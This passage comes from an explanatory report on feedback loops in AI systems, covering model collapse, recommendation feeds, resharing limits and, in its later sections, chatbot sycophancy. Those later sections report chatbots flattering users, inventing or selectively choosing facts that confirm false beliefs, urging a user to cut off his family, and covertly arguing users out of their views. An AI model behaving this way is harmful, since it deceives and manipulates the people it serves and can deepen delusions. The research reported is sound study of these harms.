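| 10% real data, 90% latest filtered output | 33% | 33% |
| 50% real data, 50% latest filtered output | 82% | 82% |

Accumulation slows this loss but no longer stops it, because the original data become an ever smaller part of the total. A constant share of real data does stop the loss, because it acts like the steady push u in the linear equation and gives the variance a level to settle at. Accumulation does better than a 10% share of real data for about 190 rounds, and worse after that. So a developer who expects only a few rounds might reasonably choose accumulation, while one who expects hundreds might prefer the constant share.

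Filters can also damp feedback if they remove errors without removing variety. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes systems in which a verifier accepts or rejects each piece of generated text before it enters the training data. A verifier that runs a program or checks a calculation adds information from outside the loop, but one that prefers familiar-looking text would act like the filter in the table. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering can each prevent harm from a model's recycled output, but that these methods fail in some cases.

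Old human text is enough to preserve variety if the world stays the same. If the world changes, a developer also needs fresh measurements that the model hasn't influenced, such as new human writing, residents' crime reports or the results of random patrols. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats regularly adding real data and keeping historical data as separate remedies. Fresh data help less if they come from people who have already adapted to the model. For example, new loan records include the defaults that the bank's predictions caused.

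The effect of the retraining interval depends on the kind of loop. In Perdomo and colleagues' model, the world responds fully before each retraining, so a longer wait only slows the loop. If the response takes time, the interval can decide whether an overcorrecting loop settles. Suppose that once drivers have fully responded to a traffic forecast, any error in it comes back reversed and 1.5 times as large. An app that retrains only after the full response has a gain of −1.5, and its errors grow. If it retrains when drivers are halfway through responding, half of the old error remains and half of the reversed error has arrived, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the errors fade.

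The same timing doesn't stop errors from growing in an amplifying loop. If the full response would return an error 1.05 times as large in the same direction, retraining halfway gives a gain of 0.5 + 0.525 = 1.025, which is still above 1. As in Bos and Bosi's model, a different retraining schedule changes only how fast the errors grow. A longer interval does give developers more time to collect outside data and compare the new model with the old one before releasing it.

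## When do recommendation feeds amplify, and when do they damp?

A recommendation feed shows a user some posts, the user clicks on a few, and the company keeps retraining the model on those clicks to pick later posts. A post that never appears can't get clicks, so the model learns little about anything it doesn't already show. Users also adapt what they post to the response they get. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and found that they tended to express more outrage after earlier outrage had brought them likes and retweets.

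Several feedback loops run through the same feed. The taste loop runs within one person, who watches a cooking video, is shown more of them and perhaps grows keener on cooking. The popularity loop runs across users, because the feed shows a much-clicked post to more people, who click on it too. The supply loop runs through posters, who copy whatever gets attention. Each loop also has a source of damping. People tire of cooking videos, a post runs out of new viewers, and a topic that everyone copies brings each poster less attention. A change to the feed can weaken one loop while strengthening another.

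### A small model of the taste loop

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a user whose opinion x lies between 0 and 1. The feed shows the user a post with stance r, and the opinion moves towards it:

x(t+1) = (1−α)·x(t) + α·r(t)

To maximise engagement, the feed shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.51 moves to 0.56, then 0.60, and ends up near 1. A user who starts at 0.49 moves to 0.44, then 0.40, and ends up near 0.

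A test on a typical user would miss this amplification. If an experimenter nudges someone from 0.70 to 0.72, the difference shrinks to 0.018 in the next round because both paths lead to 1. All of the amplification happens at the midpoint, so a small nudge reveals it only if it moves someone across that point.

De Pasquale and colleagues' simplest remedy is to replace a share ε of the recommendations with posts of random stance. Random posts have an average stance of 0.5, so the two resting levels move to about 1−ε/2 and ε/2, or 0.9 and 0.1 when ε = 0.2. The two groups of users in the example start only 0.2 apart on average, so the gap still quadruples. The random posts limit how far the loop goes but don't stop it from starting, and they also reduce engagement in the researchers' simulations. De Pasquale and colleagues expect a better trade-off from a ranking that must include some posts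 from each viewpoint but can pick the most relevant ones.

The mix of users can also drift. In another of their examples, the feed finds something to recommend to 50% of one group and 40% of another. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers resemble the users already there. The second group's share of users falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty.

### Do recommendations narrow what people choose?

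Some studies find that recommenders broaden what each person consumes but concentrate more of the group's total consumption on a few items. Suppose ten people each buy only their own favourite product, and a recommender then persuades all of them to buy coffee as well. Each person now buys two products instead of one, but coffee makes up half of all purchases.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this loop with purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 Last.fm users. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retrained them every month, and varied the share of choices that followed a recommendation from 0% to 100%. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items get equal shares and approaches 1 if one item gets everything.

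Last.fm users who followed more recommendations ended up spreading their listening more evenly, and Amazon customers showed a weaker effect in the same direction. But total Amazon purchases became more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. Another recommender, ItemKNN, increased both individual and collective variety on Last.fm, so greater individual variety doesn't always reduce collective variety.

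Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulation over time, and individual diversity fell at every level of reliance. Collective concentration grew, but more and more slowly, and seemed to be levelling off. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. That conclusion is too strong, because diversity also fell at zero reliance, where recommendations affect no choices and so can't have caused the decline.

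The measure may explain part of the trend. It seems to cover each user's whole history, and if it does, it can rise without any change in behaviour. For example, someone who buys coffee and one new product every week has a Gini coefficient of 0 after the first week and 0.41 after the tenth. The comparison between levels of reliance is therefore better evidence about recommenders than the trend over time.

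### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use by having 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, stopping once the user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted clips, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

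Luo and colleagues think the campaign changed the recommender's model by producing new clicks. The feed had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so those users had produced few clicks that could have changed the model. They think the reminder produced such clicks, and the model then recommended more entertainment. As evidence, they show that the feed shifted towards categories popular with fans of celebrity videos. Users' viewing of live streams, which a different system recommends, didn't change.

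The experiment gives stronger evidence that use rose than it does for the proposed explanation. Only 18% of users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% in the other group. If the whole effect came through the reminders, one clip of under 30 seconds must have nearly doubled late-night use among the people who received it because of the boost. That is a large effect for such a short video, even with the recommender amplifying it. Also, after the campaign, the feed's share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% above its usual level, while its share of gaming videos was 3.9% above.

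The effect faded over the eight weeks, so the loop prolonged the disturbance without making it grow indefinitely. But the platform was wrong about the direction of its intervention's effect, and probably would not have found out without a control group.

### How much weight can a feed put on engagement?

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, look for conditions under which a feed that optimises for engagement stays stable. In their model, users influence one another, and the feed chooses what stance to show each of them so as to minimise a cost. For a single user with opinion x, where 0 is neutral, and a recommended stance u, a simplified version of the cost is

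a·x² + b·u² − e·x·u

Here a is the penalty on extreme opinions, b is the penalty on forceful recommendations, and e is the reward for matching the user's opinion, which stands in for engagement. For any given x, the cheapest recommendation is u = e·x/(2b). Substituting it leaves a cost of

(a − e²/(4b))·x²

If e² is less than 4ab, the feed incurs a net penalty for extreme opinions. If e² is greater than 4ab, it receives a net reward that grows as the user becomes more extreme. Because e, the weight on engagement, is squared, doubling it requires four times the penalty on extreme opinions to offset this.

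The full model also penalises recommendations far from the user's current opinion, but this helps only up to a point. If the penalty is very large, the feed shows users their own opinion (u = x), and the cost becomes (a + b − e)·x². When e exceeds a + b, more extreme opinions still lower this cost.

Beyond the limit, the feed's best policy may let opinions grow without bound, or there may be no best policy at all. Neither outcome is certain, because people's attachment to their own beliefs also damps the loop. Mariano and Frasca have no platform data, and a commercial feed may not penalize extreme opinions. The model is most useful as a warning that a modest increase in the weight on engagement can change how the loop behaves.

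### Experiments on live feeds

Meta and outside academics ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports one that gave some users a chronological feed for three months. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't change detectably.

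In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 Facebook users in their study. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

Ranking by engagement amplified anger and hostility in the political tweets that people saw on Twitter, now X. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025), 806 users rated tweets that the ranking had chosen for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed, in February 2023. Among political tweets, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose, so engagement was a poor guide to which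 political tweets they wanted.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find hostile political posts in their feeds. Moving these posts down the feed for ten days warmed users' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled feelings by about as much.

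In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report what may be the most revealing result. They assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. The opposite move had no comparable effect. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

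This is a form of hysteresis. Most people in the Meta studies had used algorithmic feeds for years, so finding no change in their attitudes after three months without the algorithm doesn't show that it had no effect when it was first switched on.

### Why these effects don't give a platform's loop gain

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a tiny share of users, so posters had almost no reason to adapt. Even if X had only 100 million users, a poster with 10,000 followers would have had about a one-in-eight chance of reaching anyone in Piccardi and colleagues' study. If X moved hostile posts down in everyone's feed, the people posting them would lose much of their audience. They might become more polite, which would add to the two-point effect, or find insults that the language model doesn't detect, which would reduce it.

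Such comparisons also mostly miss the popularity loop, because both groups' clicks train the same model. Luo and colleagues expect some of this interference in the sleep-reminder experiment, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds.

Ten days of data also can't show whether a two-point change would fade, persist or grow, because people build up their lists of followed accounts over years. The platform-wide gain could therefore be close to 1 even if the effect on individuals is small, or close to 0 even if it is large.

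### A simulated platform that resisted repair

In a simulation, researchers can change the feed for everyone and let all the feedback loops respond. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated 500 agents for 10,000 steps using the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had a persona based on a respondent to a US election survey and could post about the news, repost and follow others. The network split along party lines, and only about 8% of follows among Democrats and Republicans went to someone in the other party. The top 10% of users held 75% to 80% of all followers, and users who were more partisan got slightly more attention.

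Larooij and Törnberg say that these patterns arose without a recommendation algorithm. But the basic feed filled five of its ten places with popular posts from accounts the agent didn't follow. The chronological version filled those places with the latest posts instead, so it is the better test of what happens without ranking. It was one of six changes they tried:

| Feed | Followers of the most-followed user | Follows across party lines | Link between partisanship and attention |
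|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 203 | 8% | weak |
| Chronological | 56 | no improvement | stronger |
| Fewer popular posts | 132 | no measurable change | no measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | little change | little change |
| More empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | 13% | much weaker |
| No follower or repost counts | 190 | little change | little change |
| No user biographies | 192 | little change | little change |

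The chronological feed largely broke the popularity loop but left the partisan divide in place. Promoting empathetic and reasoned posts narrowed the divide a little, but a small set of high-scoring posts received more of the attention. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the persistent divide to a loop in which partisan reposts determine who gets noticed, which determines whom people follow and what they see next.

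Later work with the same simulation offers a simpler explanation. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) questioned the agents before they had interacted. Agents with full personas already attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. When the researchers deleted a few lines from the personas, such as the agent's party and whom it had voted for, the share of follows that crossed party lines rose from almost zero to near the 21.5% that an earlier study found among US legislators on Twitter.

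Much of the divide therefore seems to come from the personas rather than from a feedback loop. In the linear equation, the personas' effect would be part of the outside push u, which would explain why changes to the feed did so little. But Michailidis and colleagues don't claim to have found the right persona, since no version matched all the real-world figures they checked.

### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

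Seemingly trivial details can change the outcome of such a simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Changing a persona's format but not its content shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points with one model, but by only one point with another.

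The errors differ in direction, so researchers can't simply correct for them. Larooij and Törnberg's agents were too partisan, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus where real ones stay in conflict. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with real data from Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulation matched the number of users and new threads, but not the volume of comments, the average toxicity or most features of the network. Those mismatches matter most for studying feedback, which operates through replies and connections. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), which calibrated its agents on real data, describes current simulations as far from ready for quantitative prediction.

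However, some evidence suggests that a post's position in the feed can strongly affect engagement. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 posts and tested ways to increase engagement with reliable news. Adding news posts increased engagement, as it had in a comparable study of people. Placing two added posts at the top of the feed instead of at random had a much larger effect, raising engagement about sevenfold.

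The simulated result about post position was not checked against human behavior, and position may affect people for a different reason. People often stop scrolling before they reach the lower posts, whereas each agent received the whole feed at once. For now, simulations are more useful for choosing which feedback loops to test than for measuring their gain.

### Ranking by agreement across groups

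Some designers want feeds to favour posts that people on opposing sides both value, an approach called bridging-based ranking. Larooij and Törnberg's version scored the wording of posts for qualities such as empathy. It didn't measure agreement between groups, so its modest results are weak evidence of how ranking based on that agreement would perform.

Community Notes on X is the best-known system that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them. An algorithm estimates each rater's leaning from past ratings and gives a note credit only for approval that these leanings don't explain. Suppose 900 raters on one side all approve of a note and 100 on the other side all reject it. Raw approval is 90%, but if both sides count equally, it is 50%. A note that 70% of each side approves of would score higher. Scoring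 notes this way damps the popularity loop, because a large group can't lift a note by numbers alone.

Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimate that a community note cuts reposts by about 46% after it appears, but by only about 12% over the post's whole life. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note happen before the note appears, so even a note that stopped all further reposts would prevent only about a quarter of the total.

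Notes are hard to speed up without weakening the test, because the algorithm has to wait for ratings from people who usually disagree. Most proposed notes never pass the test. X has let AI programs draft notes since 2025, which may save writing time, but people still have to rate the drafts.

### Limits on resharing

A limit on resharing can act from the first share and doesn't require anyone to judge the content. It has its largest effect on the posts that spread most, whether they are true or false. For example, a limit might cut the average number of further shares that each share leads to by a fifth. If that number was 0.5, the average cascade shrinks from 2 shares to 1.67. If it was 0.95, the average cascade shrinks from 20 shares to about 4. If it was 1.2, it falls to 0.96, and a cascade that could have grown until it ran out of people ends after 25 shares on average.

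In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been through five or more forwards. The company reported a 70% fall in such messages. There was no control group, but the limit probably caused much of the fall, because the restriction was direct and the fall was large and came soon after. The figure doesn't show how many of the missing messages were false or whether people shared the same claims in other ways.

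Another of the 2020 Meta experiments removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues report in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023) that these users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events, but their attitudes didn't change detectably. Everyone else on Facebook could still reshare, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if Facebook limited resharing for everyone.

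## When do chatbots amplify their users' beliefs?

A chatbot can write a new reply to fit whatever the user has just said, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. If the reply agrees, the user may come back with a firmer version of the same belief and get firmer agreement. This conversation loop can repeat in seconds. A slower approval loop runs through training. Users give good ratings to replies that agree with them, the developer trains the next model on those ratings, and the next model agrees more. Both loops depend on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says.

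### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that score well on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

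A small example shows how dilution can have a large effect. Suppose users' approval rises in proportion to sycophancy, s, while the primary signal penalises its square. If ratings have weight w, training looks for the s that maximises

w·a·s − (1−w)·c·s²

where a and c are constants. The best s is proportional to w/(1−w), so raising the weight on ratings from 10% to 30% makes the model almost four times as sycophantic.

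OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released the update. The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

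By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that bad behaviour could block a release even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

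The episode covers at most one cycle of the approval loop. Ratings changed the model, but OpenAI doesn't report whether flattered users then rewarded flattery more. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which sycophantic replies increased users' trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. If agreement makes users want more agreement, each round of ratings would push the next model further towards sycophancy. Measuring that gain would take several rounds of training, and there seem to be no published measurements.

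### A rational user and a sycophantic bot

Researchers have studied the conversation loop more, partly because of cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to talk with a chatbot, Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether something similar could happen to a user who reasons perfectly.

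In their model, a user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user says either "safe" or "dangerous", at random, in proportion to their current belief.
2. The bot privately receives two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just gave, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
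4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is always honest.

Each report multiplies the user's odds on the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.5¹² is about 130, the user becomes more than 99% sure of the falsehood once they have received 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulate 10,000 conversations for each value of π and count how many reach this point within 100 rounds.

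The rate is close to zero for an honest bot, already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and one half at π = 1, where the bot provides no information about vaccines. Whichever side gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, and by symmetry that is the false side half of the time. The model's rules imply that about 74% of users end up sure of whatever they said first.

To separate sycophancy from inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that makes a random claim with probability π instead of an agreeable one. The following rates, calculated from the model's rules, show how much the difference matters:

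| π | Users sure of the falsehood, sycophantic bot | Users sure of the falsehood, bot with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |

Sycophantic errors depend on what the user believes, so an early error makes later errors in the same direction more likely, whereas random errors mostly cancel out.

The model also has a threshold. Honest reports pull the user towards the truth, while sycophantic ones push them further in whichever direction they already lean. The two balance when the user's confidence in the truth is

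0.5 − 0.1·(1−π)/π

At π = 0.5 the threshold is 40%, and a user whose confidence falls below it tends to keep losing confidence. If π is below 1/6, the formula gives a negative number, so honest reports have the larger effect on average, whatever the user believes. Unlucky runs of reports can still mislead some users within 100 rounds.

### Truthful bots and wary users

A bot that can never invent anything can still choose which of its two facts to mention. If the user says "dangerous", the chance that at least one fact supports this is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, whereas an honest bot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. At π = 1, the share of users who become sure of the falsehood falls from 50% to about 15%, still far above the 0.7% for an honest bot.

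Warning users also helps. Chandra and colleagues told users how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but left them to work out from the conversation how often it is sycophantic (π). Far fewer users then became sure of the falsehood. The rate was significantly higher than for an honest bot only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, because a wary user soon notices a bot that agrees with everything and stops learning from it. The truthful sycophant did more harm to wary users than the one that invents things. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

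The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, so these rates are weak evidence of how common delusions are. The mechanism is more believable than the rates, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested the truthful version of it on 557 people. They were asked to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess, and between rounds a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, although it is a valid example.

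With the unmodified chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot showed even numbers from a random list, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When the researchers told the chatbot to praise people and make them feel clever, 11.8% found it, which was no worse than with the unmodified chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments. The task is abstract and nobody cared much about the answer, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to politics or health. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on problem-solving, found an effect in the same direction, with a less sycophantic chatbot changing more of its users' wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones.

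### Who influences whom in delusional conversations?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the conversation loop in 390,447 real messages between chatbots and 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using them. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

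The researchers then fitted a model in which every delusional message raises the log-odds of later ones, by an amount that fades over time. (Raising the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Influence can take four paths:

| Path | Initial strength, log-odds | Half-life, turns | Average influence at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
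| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users have a strong effect on the chatbot, but it shrinks from 5.68 to about 0.06 after three turns. The chatbot's effect on itself shrinks only from 1.25 to 0.55 in that time, so its own earlier messages do most to keep a delusion going. This makes sense because a language model reads the conversation so far and tends to continue it in a similar way. Mehta and colleagues point out that developers have been working to make models more consistent, which is a drawback once a conversation has gone wrong.

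These estimates also suggest that the loop gets stronger as delusional messages become more common. One delusional message from the chatbot adds a total of about 4 units of log-odds across its later turns. In the model, an average chatbot with no earlier delusional messages endorses a delusion about 7% of the time. At that rate, a small rise in log-odds adds about 7 percentage points per unit, so one delusional message leads to about 0.25 more on average. At 50%, it adds about 25 points per unit, so one delusional message leads to about one more, even without counting the user's contribution. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it would explain how a chatbot could recover from an isolated lapse and still get stuck in a long delusional conversation.

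To test whether the chatbot influences the user or only echoes them, Mehta and colleagues added a path from chatbot to user to their model. This improved the fit by a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters, far more than chance could explain. But with this much data, even a weak dependence is easy to detect. Averaged over the users' 180,921 messages, the added path raises the probability the model assigns to what the user actually did by less than 1%.

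The dependence also might not be causal. Like a Granger test, the method shows only that the chatbot's past messages help to predict the user's next ones. The statistical model assumes a constant baseline for each person, so the effects of a worsening illness could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The labelling may add to the problem, because the language model was given the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore have affected how the user's answer was labelled.

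The choice of participants also limits the results, because Mehta and colleagues had logs only from people whose conversations went badly and couldn't see how often similar conversations end without escalating. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 users from the same sources and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. That leaves few messages without sycophancy for comparison. Mehta and colleagues also didn't model the messages in which a chatbot refused or corrected the user, which is where any damping would be.

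### Can people learn an AI's bias?

Inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but researchers can study the same kind of loop with harmless judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on those responses answered "sad" 65.3% of the time.

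The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot also trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", and it ended up with a 3-point bias. When they used random answers with the same 3-point bias, it answered "sad" every time. If nothing in the faces helps to predict the answer, the best strategy is to always guess the more common one.

A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased network. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers and an average of 56.3% afterwards, reaching 61.4% in the final block. The network had been trained on answers with a 3.1-point bias, and this group's bias rose by an average of 6.4 points, about twice as much. The experiment ended there, so testing whether the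 bias keeps growing would require retraining the network on the second group's answers and repeating the process.

The bias toward answering "sad" did not grow significantly when people took the network's place. A second group saw the first group's answers and then answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another group, which saw the second group's answers, also showed no significant change. People who worked alone lost most of their initial bias with practice, so the network amplified the bias despite some natural damping.

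Trust in AI was part of the reason. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 17% when the researchers told them the network was another person. Trust can also help. In a different task, judging the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they gave their estimates before seeing its answer.

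Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. After seeing these pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. There was no such increase in a group that saw abstract patterns instead. The study didn't measure how long the change lasted.

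### Conversations that weaken a belief

Chatbots can also weaken their users' beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

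Later tests have found similar effects. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short conversations with AI also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, and attributes the earlier result mainly to the facts in the chatbot's replies. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a test where researchers told a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. People became less confident in both cases, for up to 21 days. This suggests that a chatbot's agreement doesn't always make people surer of themselves. They may become less confident because seeing the arguments reminds them that an issue is complicated.

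In most of these studies, the researchers chose the topic and told the chatbot what to do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot discreetly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

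The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support, with a margin of error that includes zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, since it brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. People noticed that the chatbot was somewhat biased and were less willing to keep using it.

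This is good evidence that one link, from chatbot to user, is weak in everyday conversation. It doesn't measure the whole loop, because the researchers fixed the chatbot's side at the start and had it argue against the user's view instead of agreeing with it. There was also far less conversation than in the delusion cases. People in the covert group had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, while the people in Mehta and colleagues' study had exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages with chatbots, many of them on a single obsession they had chosen themselves.

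### What sets the direction?

A simple equation can reconcile most of these results. Let x be the gap between what someone believes and what the evidence supports. Suppose that other people and sources close a share d of the gap each day, and that the chatbot's replies change it by w·c·x, where w is how much the user relies on the chatbot and c is how closely its replies follow the user's view. Then

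x(t+1) = (1 − d + w·c)·x(t)

The chatbot's effect has the same sign as c, which is positive if the chatbot agrees or picks confirming examples, zero if its replies don't depend on what the user thinks, and negative if it corrects the user. The belief runs away if w·c is greater than d. For example, with the invented values d = 0.05, w = 0.1 and c = 0.8, the gain is 1.03 and the gap doubles about every 23 days. If the user relies on the chatbot half as much, the gain is 0.99 and the gap slowly closes. With the original reliance and a chatbot that corrects the user (c = −0.8), the gain is 0.87.

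Developers largely control c through the weight they give to users' approval and how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. They can measure part of it before release by asking the chatbot the same question with opposite opinions attached, for example whether films are getting longer and whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot that says yes to both has a high c. Developers need to test long conversations separately, because the chatbot's earlier messages also affect its later ones.

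Warnings act on w, so they weaken correction as well as flattery. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive to those who had first read that it was biased against their side. For a user with a false belief, making the chatbot less sycophantic is therefore a better remedy than making the user distrust it.

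The user's surroundings determine d, and d can change as the belief grows. Someone who sees friends every day and mentions the theory to them has a source of damping that the chatbot doesn't control. Torres lost much of that damping when he cut ties with his family. Such a loss could make a fading loop start to grow, even if the chatbot stays the same.

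## Do AI traders steady markets or destabilise them?

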